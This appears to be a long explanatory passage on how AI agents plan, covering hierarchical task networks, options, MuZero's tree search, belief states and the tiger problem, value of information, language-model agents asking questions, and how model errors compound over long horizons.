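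Knoblock wrote a program called ALPINE that chooses what to plan first. In the rooms where the STRIPS robot pushed boxes, for example, a planner can plan each box's route while ignoring the doors, then add steps to open doors where needed. Opening a door doesn't move a box, so the added steps don't change the routes. But if the goal is to close a certain door, the door is no longer a detail to add later, and ALPINE divides the problem differently.

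ALPINE guarantees that filling in the details won't undo what the outline achieved, but sometimes the details can't be filled in. For example, the outline may send a box through a door that the robot can't open. Knoblock tested the program on the robot's rooms, machine-shop scheduling and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With ALPINE's divisions, a planner searched much less and found shorter plans than it did without them. It performed about as well as it did with guidance written by people.

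Many planning problems seem hard mainly because their goals have several parts. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner define a measure of difficulty called width, which is roughly the number of facts a search must track together. They show that many standard test problems have small width when the goal is a single fact, so even a simple search with no guidance can solve them quickly. They then use the same kind of search to split larger goals into a series of sub-goals. An agent's success on each part separately is therefore weak evidence that it can achieve them all together.

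### Planning in larger units

People plan in large units and leave the details until later. The driver plans a step such as "drive to the landing" rather than thousands of turns of the steering wheel.

One way to give a program such units is a *hierarchical task network*, in which a person writes down how to break large tasks into smaller ones. For the delivery, part of it might look like this:

```
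task: deliver(medicine, clinic)
    method by-bridge, if the bridge is open:
        drive to bridge, cross, drive to clinic
    method by-ferry, if the ferry has room:
        drive to landing, board ferry, drive to clinic
```

The planner picks a method whose condition holds, then breaks down each of its steps in the same way until only basic actions remain. If a method fails, the planner goes back and tries another. It considers only the combinations that the author wrote down, which keeps the search small but means it can miss easy solutions. For example, a colleague across the river might be able to come over and collect the medicine, but this network would never produce that plan. A planner that chains effects could find it if its model included the colleague.

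*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes a larger unit of action, called an *option*, that an agent can also learn by trial. An option has three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. In the paper's example of opening a door, the agent can start the option wherever there is a door. It then follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open.

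An option can also end because something has gone wrong. The driver's option "drive to the landing" might end at the landing, at a roadblock, or after two hours in traffic. To plan with it, the driver needs to predict how likely each ending is, how long it will take to get there and what the drive will cost, but not the individual turns.

Sutton and colleagues treat a basic action as an option that always lasts one step. A planner can therefore mix basic actions and longer options in the same search, and the methods that work for single actions also work for options. If the driver can reach the clinic with three options in a row and has ten to choose from each time, the planner has only 1,000 sequences to compare.

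The policy inside an option need not involve planning. A driver may plan the route but turn the wheel by habit. Most skilled behaviour probably combines habit and planning, so whether an agent plans can depend on which level of its behaviour one looks at.

### Letting learned judgement guide the search

An agent needs far less search if it can tell a promising state from a poor one. In the crate puzzle, suppose the driver knew how many moves each arrangement was from the goal. Two moves would remain after putting C on the floor, three after putting C on B, and four after putting B on C. The driver could choose the right first move just by comparing these numbers.

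A rough judgement can mislead, however. Putting B onto C is the worst of the three moves, but it would look best if the driver counted how many parts of the goal each arrangement met, because it immediately achieves one of the two parts.

The function that gives the worth of each state is called a *value function*. Sutton and colleagues state the rule that connects the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow:

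`V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]`

Here r(s, a) is the reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If each move of the hoist costs one point and γ is 1, the start is worth −1 + (−2) = −3. An agent that knew V exactly would only need to look one step ahead. In practice, the agent has only an estimate of V, which it can correct by looking further ahead.

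The program MuZero, from the company DeepMind, combines a learned estimate with search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, didn't give it the rules of the games it plays. Its neural networks do three jobs:

- They turn what the agent has observed into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that represents the present position.
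- From a hidden state and an action, they predict the reward and the next hidden state.
- From a hidden state, they estimate its value and give each action a probability of being the one to choose.

Training only requires a hidden state to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves. It can therefore leave out details that don't affect play, even if the screen can't be redrawn from what remains.

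MuZero uses a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. At each state in the tree, it chooses the action with the highest score:

`score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))`

Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The total counts visits to all the actions at that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. Suppose a one-player game offers three actions, and the search has completed 16 cycles:

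| Action | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 |
| Right | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Jump | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.50 = 0.90 |

Jump has the lowest average, but the search has tried it only once, so it gets the largest bonus and the highest score. In the next cycle, the search follows Jump to the state it leads to and picks an untried action there. The model predicts the next state, the search adds it to the tree, and the network estimates its value at, say, 0.3.

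The search then passes this value back along the branch. If there are no rewards on the way and γ is 1, the average for Jump falls from 0.4 to (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35. Jump's bonus also shrinks because the search has now tried it twice, and its score drops to 0.69. In the next cycle, the search tries Left.

MuZero runs 800 of these cycles for each move in a board game and 50 in the Atari video games. It then picks its real move according to how often the search tried each move. An empty Go board has 361 points, which allow about 130,000 pairs of opening moves, so 800 cycles can examine only a tiny fraction of them. The search is useful because the network's probabilities direct it to the few moves that are likely to matter.

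The search also trains the network. After each game, MuZero adjusts the network's probabilities towards the choices the search made, so the next search starts from better guesses. Trained this way, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It also set a record for the average score across 57 Atari games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the trained program more time to search. In Go, it kept getting stronger up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as its searches in training. In the Atari games, improvement levelled off at around 100 cycles, and MuZero played well even when it followed the network's first choice without searching. The network seemed to have learned most of what the search could find by the end of training.

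### Where search helped and where a little was enough

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested what search contributed to MuZero. They trained versions that used the full search for only some purposes and compared them on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, video games and the control of simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained agent scores 0 per cent and the full program 100 per cent.

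| What the agent uses the full search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead when learning) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves in training | 66.7% |
| Setting the targets that the network learns from | 68.5% |
| Training moves and learning targets | 90.3% |
| Training moves, learning targets and moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the network better examples to learn from and led the agent into more useful situations. After training, an agent could usually perform almost as well without search. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (a task in which the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum), where search during the final test made a large difference.

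The search rarely had to look far ahead. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents that looked only two steps ahead during training learned to play reasonably well. Deeper search helped somewhat in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and the video game Ms. Pacman, but it hurt performance in Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. A shallow search can work because the value estimate at the end of each branch approximates the rewards that would come later.

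More search in the final test sometimes lowered scores. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of cycles to 625, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the usual setting, possibly because errors in the model's predictions built up. Replacing the learned model with a perfect one, the real game itself, didn't help much on most of these tasks and improved the median by only about two points.

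Search without good judgement failed badly in one test. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the network's probabilities. In Sokoban, which has five possible moves, it tried each one and took the move with the highest estimated value. The agent did much worse than with no search, even though it used the real game to predict each result.

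The problem came from the network's value estimates, which were less reliable after moves the agent seldom made because the network had learned from positions in the agent's own play. An agent that compares every move and takes the highest estimate tends to pick a move whose value is overestimated. The usual search mostly avoids this because the network's probabilities steer it toward moves the agent often makes.

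Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. Searching with the real game as the model raised the agents' scores somewhat, especially for those that had seen few mazes. But their scores stayed well below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude from this that search can't make up for judgement that doesn't carry over to a new situation, and that an agent whose judgement does carry over may not need search. In Go, however, search seems to help when an agent's judgement is good enough to pick out a few promising moves but not to choose among them. The experiments also gave agents few chances to benefit from planning. Each agent learned a single task, most of the tasks involved little chance or hidden information, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test games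 don't require much planning.

Reasoning models, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, also do extra work at run time. Such a model can propose a step, write down what would follow, and try something else if that leads to a dead end. This resembles forward search, but the model doesn't keep count of what it has tried, and nothing forces it to consider every alternative. It can also write down sub-goals, which may interfere with one another as the crates do. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft tested their programs in the game itself, so their success doesn't show how far they could have got by reasoning alone.

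## When to gather information before acting

The driver could see where all three crates stood before moving any of them, but nobody at the depot can see whether the bridge, an hour's drive away, is open. When part of the state is hidden like this, the best first step may be to gather information.

### Keeping track of what might be true

An agent that can't see the whole state can keep a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the states it might be in. Suppose the driver thinks the bridge is open with probability 0.6. A colleague who is right about the bridge 80 per cent of the time, whether it is open or shut, then says that it is open. To update the belief state by Bayes' rule, the driver multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of hearing that answer if the state were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

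```
open:  0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48     0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.86
shut:  0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08     0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14
```

The agent's own actions may also change the state, so it has to carry its old beliefs forward before it takes account of what it sees. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a rule that does both:

`b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(o | a, b)`

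Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the action, o is what the agent then observes, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′. The sum uses the world model to predict where the action leads. The factor P(o | s′, a) is the chance of that observation in the new state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In one example, a robot is somewhere in a corridor of four squares. It can recognize only the third square, which is its goal, and it is equally likely to start in any of the others. It tries to move one square east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it one square west, unless a wall is in the way. If it doesn't then see the goal, its belief state, from west to east, becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the belief state becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident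 that it is at the east end, although it hasn't recognized any square.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that if the model is correct, the agent needs to remember nothing about its past beyond the probability of each state it could be in. It needs all of these probabilities, not just the most likely state. For example, a robot may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it assumed it was on the more likely floor, it would have no reason to go and read a sign.

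Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, any action may both change the world and reveal something about it, so observing isn't a separate kind of step. For example, stopping to ask the way gives the driver information but also takes time. Driving to the bridge shows whether it is open, but by then the driver is too late for the ferry.

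### Listening for a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a game. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind either door at random.

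At first, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one earns (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 points on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that it is there rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door would still lose points on average:

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

If the agent listens again and still hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door earns about 6.7 points on average. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the two sounds cancel out, and the agent is as uncertain as it was before it first listened.

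The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes 2.7 listens on average and earns about 4 points per game. The agent still meets the tiger about 3 per cent of the time, because listening further would lose more points than it saved. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening to 65 per cent, the best policy was to listen until the difference was five.

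### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns something before it chooses. The engineer Ronald Howard showed how to calculate it in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Howard wanted a measure that took account of consequences as well as probabilities. Claude Shannon's theory of information, developed for communications, uses only probabilities, so two equally unlikely pieces of news contain the same amount of information even if one is about the listener's life savings and the other is about supper.

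For the trip to the clinic, suppose the bridge has a 60 per cent chance of being open, and a driver who chooses it will arrive on time if it is open but not if it is shut. The ferry offers a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time, whether or not the bridge is open. With no further information, the driver should take the ferry.

Now suppose the driver can find out for certain whether the bridge is open before setting out. If it is, the driver takes it and arrives on time. If it is shut, the driver takes the ferry:

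0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

The information therefore raises the chance of success by 18 percentage points. If getting it takes a phone call, and the delay lowers the chance of success by 5 points on either route, the driver should still call, because the overall chance of success is then 83 per cent.

The colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time is less useful. On average, in 100 trips, this colleague says "open" 56 times and the driver takes the bridge, which is open on 48 of those trips. On the other 44 trips, the colleague says "shut" and the driver takes the ferry, which has a 0.7 chance of success. The overall chance of success is therefore 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.7 = 0.788.

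| What the driver does | Chance of success | After the cost of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the ferry without asking | 70% | 70% |
| Asks someone who is always right | 88% | 83% |
| Asks someone who is right 80% of the time | 78.8% | 73.8% |

The call is worth making only if the colleague is right more than about 72 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, even a free call would not help, because hearing "open" would raise the probability that the bridge is open to just 69 per cent, and the driver would still take the ferry. In general, information is worth nothing to a planner if no possible answer would change its choice.

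Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. If we take his unit to be a million dollars, the company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which earns it about $281,000 on average.

Learning its own cost in advance would add only about $10,000 to this. Learning the lowest rival bid alone would add $281,000, because the company could then bid just below its rival or stay out. The rival's bid has only twice the range of the company's cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much. Learning both facts would add $302,000, slightly more than the two separate values combined. A company that knows only the rival's bid may still win a contract at a loss, or stay out when its own cost is low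 enough for a profit. Knowing its cost as well prevents both mistakes.

Howard also used the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what any study could be worth. The driver should never give up more than 18 points for a report on the bridge, however good the source. But this value is an average, and even accurate information can lead to a worse result. In a later paper, Howard calculated that knowing its own cost would reduce the company's profit in 7 cases out of 32. For example, the company may learn that its cost is low and lower its bid when the higher bid would have won.

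### Overconfidence and unasked questions

An agent has to calculate the value of information from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the driver believes that the bridge is open with probability 0.95, although the true figure is still 0.6. The bridge then seems to offer a 95 per cent chance of success, and a perfect check would seem to raise this to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 98.5 per cent. Because that gain of 3.5 points is smaller than the 5 points lost by making the call, the driver heads for the bridge without calling and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Calling first would have raised this to 83 per cent, and taking the ferry without calling would have raised it to 70 per cent.

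The driver's arithmetic is correct, but the false belief leads to the wrong route and makes the call that would correct that belief seem not worth making. The fallible colleague can't help this driver even if the call is free, because if the colleague says "shut", the driver still thinks the bridge is open with probability 0.83 and takes it.

A driver should give up 5 points for a perfect check of the bridge if they believe it is open with a probability between about 0.17 and 0.93. The check is worth most, 21 points, at 0.7, because the two routes then look equally good. At 0.5, where the driver is least sure whether the bridge is open, it is worth only 15. An agent that always checks whatever it is most uncertain about may therefore miss a more useful check.

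Too little confidence also stops a driver from checking. A driver who thinks the probability that the bridge is open is 0.1 values the check at 3 points, declines it and takes the ferry. This does less harm than overconfidence, since the ferry succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but the mistake may last longer. An overconfident driver finds the bridge closed on four trips in ten, while a driver who always avoids it gets no evidence that it is usually open.

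### Why exact planning is out of reach

A complete plan needs a branch for everything the agent might observe. In the tiger game, the agent has three actions and may hear the tiger on either side. There are 3 one-step plans. A two-step plan has a first action and then one action for each sound, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 two-step plans. There are 2,187 plans of three steps, more than 14 million of four, and more than 600 trillion of five.

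Most of these plans are never the best choice, whatever the agent believes, and Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm avoids building most of them. But it still became impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 possible observations. Just twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation produce more than a million states, and a belief state needs a probability for each one.

Faster computers won't remove this difficulty. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) note in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* that planning with belief states is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

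Practical planners therefore use approximations. Many replace the full belief state with a weighted sample of possible states, called particles. Point-based methods work out good plans for a small set of representative belief states and use those plans for other belief states. The simplest approach is one-step lookahead, in which the agent compares acting now with asking one question and then acting.

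One-step lookahead can miss the value of observations that are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent in the tiger game may also walk away and score nothing. After one listen, opening a door would lose 6.5 points on average, so walking away would still be better. A planner that considers only one listen concludes that listening can't change its choice, and it leaves. Listening until one door had a lead of two would have gained it about 4 points on average. To know that information is worthless, a planner has to consider everything it might go on to learn, not just the next answer.

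### Whether language-model agents ask when they should

Grand and colleagues tested how people and language models balance asking and acting in a version of Battleship. One player, the Captain, tries to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board in at most 40 shots. The Captain can also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Three language models played as Captain on the same 18 boards, three times on each.

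The researchers scored each Captain from 0 to 1, with credit for hitting ships and a penalty for wasted shots. OpenAI's GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 0.72. The older GPT-4o scored 0.45, and Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, scored 0.37. The two weaker models used nearly all their questions, and Llama 4 Scout tended to ask them all at the start. GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions and saved some for later.

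Llama 4 Scout could have deduced the answers to 18.5 per cent of its questions without asking, and GPT-4o could have done so for 14.6 per cent. Human pairs that asked more questions generally did better, but the models that asked the most did worst. So the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it seeks information.

Grand and colleagues then gave the models a program that kept an approximate belief state. It generated boards that fitted the shots so far and weighted them by the answers, allowing for a 10 per cent chance that an answer was wrong. The program helped in three ways:

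- It had the language model propose several questions and picked the one with the greatest expected reduction in uncertainty about the board.
- It picked the shot most likely to hit.
- It asked a question only if, after a small discount for the delay, the answer would give the next shot a better chance than a shot taken now.

Better questions alone raised the scores of the two weaker models by less than 0.03, because the models made little use of the answers. With all three kinds of help, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.76 and GPT-4o scored 0.78. Each beat the human players in more than 80 per cent of comparisons on the same board and beat GPT-5 in 67 per cent. Llama 4 Scout did this at about 1 per cent of GPT-5's cost.

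The method depends on a program that can generate every kind of board the game allows. Such a program is easy to write for Battleship but would be very hard to write for a hospital or a company's computer network. GPT-5 gained no significant benefit from the program's choice of questions or shots, so stronger models may already do much of this work themselves. Grand and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 with the program deciding when to ask, because of the expense.

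An assistant faces a similar choice when a user's request is ambiguous. *Value of Information* (2026) applies Howard's idea to this case. The agent estimates how much the answer to each question would improve its decision and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar system, REVOIR, which uses samples to estimate the values of asking and acting. In its test on ambiguous questions, a single language model generates five possible interpretations, estimates how likely each one is, generates five clarifying questions and writes the answer. If that model is overconfident about what the user means, the calculation will be wrong in the same way as it was for the driver who was 95 per cent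 sure of the bridge.

Agents that work in software can also explore their surroundings themselves. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) reports that their understanding of those surroundings is limited mainly by too little exploration, and less by trouble retrieving what they have seen. It attributes the lack of exploration to the usual practice of optimizing agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible.

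*Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a separate period of exploration before the agent starts its task. The agent writes a summary of what it finds, including what each action requires and which attempts failed, and uses it to carry out the task. This guarantees some exploration, but an agent that explores without a goal can't tell which facts would change its choice, so it will spend some effort on facts it never needs.

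Agents can find useful information and still not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that type commands into a computer, the agents found the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent of cases. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90 per cent of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7 per cent.

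Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look up information they expect to need but rarely change their strategy when they find something unexpected. However, agents might ignore a planted solution because using it looks like cheating. Planting bad news instead, such as a notice that a bridge is closed, would help separate the two explanations, since agents have no reason to think that heeding the notice is cheating.

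## How errors in the model limit a plan

Even an agent that has asked every question worth asking plans with a model that is wrong in places. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each step turns out as the model predicts with probability 0.95, and a single failure ruins the plan. If the failures are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 per cent. For a 50-step plan to succeed half the time, each step has to work about 98.6 per cent of the time.

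| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, a plan of 13 or 14 steps has about an even chance of succeeding. At 99 per cent, a plan can run to 69 steps with the same odds. Cutting the failure rate per step from 5 to 1 per cent therefore lets the agent plan about five times as far.

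The steps of a real plan rarely fail independently. Suppose all 50 steps of a plan rely on the same road map, which has a 95 per cent chance of being up to date and is useless otherwise. Each step still works 95 per cent of the time, but the steps succeed or fail together, so the whole plan also succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

Averages can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose a driver spends half the days in a familiar town, where every step works, and half in an unfamiliar one, where each step works 90 per cent of the time. The average is again 95 per cent, but this driver completes about half of all 50-step plans, nearly all of them in the familiar town.

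Multiplying the success probabilities of a plan's steps can make the plan look too safe. A step that goes slightly wrong may leave the agent in a state that its model covers badly, which makes the next step less reliable. But many failures do no lasting harm if the agent notices them and tries again.

### The simulation lemma

Many plans don't simply succeed or fail. A theorem called the *simulation lemma* covers the more general case, in which an agent collects rewards along the way and its model gets some of the probabilities wrong. The lemma limits how far the reward that a policy earns in the model can differ from what it earns in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form in use today, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step:

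`|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2 × (1 − γ)²)`

V(s) is the total reward the policy earns on average from state s, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ, and V̂(s) is the model's prediction of that total. ε_R is the model's largest error in predicting the reward for a single step. ε_T is its largest error in predicting the next state, measured by adding up the absolute errors in probability over all possible next states. If a road is clear 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 81 per cent, it also underestimates the chance of a blocked road by one percentage point, so ε_T is 0.02.

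The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps whose rewards count. The effect of errors about rewards grows in proportion to this horizon, but the effect of errors about transitions grows with its square. Over a longer horizon, the model can make more transition errors, and each one affects predictions for more later steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats errors about transitions as the more serious problem.

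Over long horizons, the lemma overstates the damage. Its usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, so the total can exceed 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model's forecast and reality still have in common. After t steps, this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which is the same multiplication as in the chain of 50 steps. It gives them a limit that nobody can improve on:

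`|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ × (1 − ε_T/2))`

Consider a model that gets every reward right but misplaces one per cent of the probability at each step:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible reward | Limit on the error, original lemma | Limit on the error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 (8% of the highest reward) |
| 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 100 | 99 | 49.7 (50%) |
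| 1,000 steps (γ = 0.999) | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 (91%) |

A model that is a good guide to the next 10 steps may be almost useless over 1,000. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better analysis won't remove the dependence on the horizon, and that improvements have to come from how researchers train the model.

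These limits describe the worst case. Lobel and Parr reach theirs with an example that amounts to a machine producing one point at every step forever, while the model assumes a one per cent chance at each step that the machine will break down permanently. All the model's errors point in the same direction, and nothing later in the model can undo them. If errors cancel out or their effects fade, the real gap is much smaller.

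Kearns and Singh used the lemma to work out how much experience an agent needs before it can trust its model. Under their guarantee, to plan twice as many steps ahead with everything else unchanged, an agent needs probabilities four times as accurate, which takes sixteen times as many visits to each state.

One algorithm counts the agent's visits to each state and plans only with the states it knows well, treating all the others as a single unknown state. It has been proved that at least one of two options is always open to the agent. It can earn nearly the best possible reward without leaving the states it knows, or it has a reasonable chance of soon reaching one it doesn't know, where it can improve the model.

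### When a shorter view works better

If errors do more harm over a long horizon, an agent with a poor model might do better by giving less weight to the distant future. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. An agent can shorten its planning horizon by planning with a smaller γ than the one used to calculate its final score.

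The experiment used 1,000 small random worlds, each with 10 states and 2 actions. An action in a given state could lead to any of five states, with random probabilities, and earned a random average reward between 0 and 1. The agent received records of 5 to 50 runs of 10 random actions each, and built its model by counting what followed each action. With five runs, it had an average of only two or three observations of each action in each state.

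The agent then found the best policy in its model for each of several values of γ from 0 to 0.99. Jiang and colleagues scored these policies in the true world, where γ was always 0.99. As the planning γ rose, the policies improved up to a point and then got worse. With more data, the best planning γ was higher in almost all of the 1,000 worlds. But on average it stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of about three steps in a task where about a hundred steps counted.

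A related test scored policies inside the model that the agent had used to plan, and looking further ahead always seemed to help. An agent that judged its plans only by its own model would therefore have no reason to stop at the shorter horizon.

Jiang and colleagues explain the result as overfitting, like drawing a curve through every point in noisy data. With γ at 0, the agent just takes the largest immediate reward, so errors about transitions can't mislead it. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on what the model predicts. Ten states and two actions allow 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them are candidates when γ is high enough. With that many candidates and little data, some bad policies will look good by luck.

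For rewards of at most 1, they prove that the loss from planning this way is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

```
(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval) × (1 − γ))
    + 2 / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2 × S × A × Π / δ) / (2n) )
```

Here γ_eval is the γ used for scoring, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of candidate policies. The top line is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which falls as γ rises. The line below it is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

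The formula explains the shape of the results but is too loose for choosing γ. With γ_eval at 0.99 and γ at 0.6, the top line alone comes to 97.5, even though no policy can earn more than 100. To choose γ, an agent can instead build a model from part of its data and test the policies it finds on the rest. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the agent's losses came close to those of the best fixed γ at every amount of data.

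Planning less far ahead also helped when the model was accurate but the search wasn't thorough. Jiang and colleagues used a form of Monte Carlo tree search on a test problem called RockSample, varying how many futures it sampled and how far ahead they went. An intermediate depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

Random worlds probably favour short horizons, because each action can lead to as many as half the states, and after a few steps it hardly matters where the agent started. In many real tasks, actions have important consequences much later. A driver who looked only a few minutes ahead would have no reason to turn west for the ferry. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies features of a task's rewards and transitions that limit how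 much an agent with an accurate model loses by looking less far ahead.

### Short predictions from real situations

An agent can also avoid long predictions without ignoring the distant future. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, describe model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an algorithm that starts each prediction from a state the agent visited in the real environment and runs the model for only a few steps. It trains a policy on many of these short sequences. The task can therefore be much longer than any sequence the model has to predict.

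The number of predicted steps, k, involves a trade-off. Without the model, the agent would learn only from data that an older version of its policy had collected. Predictions show what the current policy would lead to, but each step adds some of the model's error. Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how far the true reward can fall below the predicted one. For rewards of at most 1, it simplifies to

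`shortfall ≤ 2 × [ ε_π × γᵏ / (1 − γ)² + k × ε_m / (1 − γ) ]`

Here ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since the agent collected its data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the new policy. One more step lowers the limit as long as γᵏ × ε_π is greater than ε_m. Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 0.1. If ε_m is 0.09, the limit is lowest at 11 steps. If ε_m is 0.1 or more, the agent shouldn't use the model at all.

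Janner and colleagues first derived a more cautious limit, which assumed nothing about how accurate the model remains when the policy changes. Taken literally, this limit implied that the agent should never use the model. They then measured the errors of trained models as the policy changed, and found that the errors grew more slowly in models trained on more data. The case for using the model therefore depends on this measurement and could fail in a task where models generalize badly.

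*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) reports that MBPO needed less experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best model-free ones. It also worked on tasks so long that other model-based methods failed completely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, once the model is reliable enough, practical versions often train on 5 to 20 times as much predicted data as real data, keeping the real data to limit the effect of the model's errors.

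Later methods rely on the model more in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how much error builds up around each state and sets the planning horizon accordingly. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the predictions to match. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

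### Why search makes errors worse

An agent that picks the plan with the best predicted result will tend to be disappointed, even if its predictions are right on average. Suppose a driver is choosing among three routes, each with a 60 per cent chance of success. The driver's estimate for each route is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, independently of the others, and the driver takes the route with the highest estimate. One time in eight, all three estimates are too low and the highest is 50 per cent. Otherwise, the highest is 70 per cent. On average, the driver expects the chosen route to work 67.5 per cent of the time, but it works only 60 per cent.

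James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In the example, it gives the driver a wrong expectation but does not lead to a worse route, because the three routes are equally good. It does more harm when the driver knows some routes better than others.

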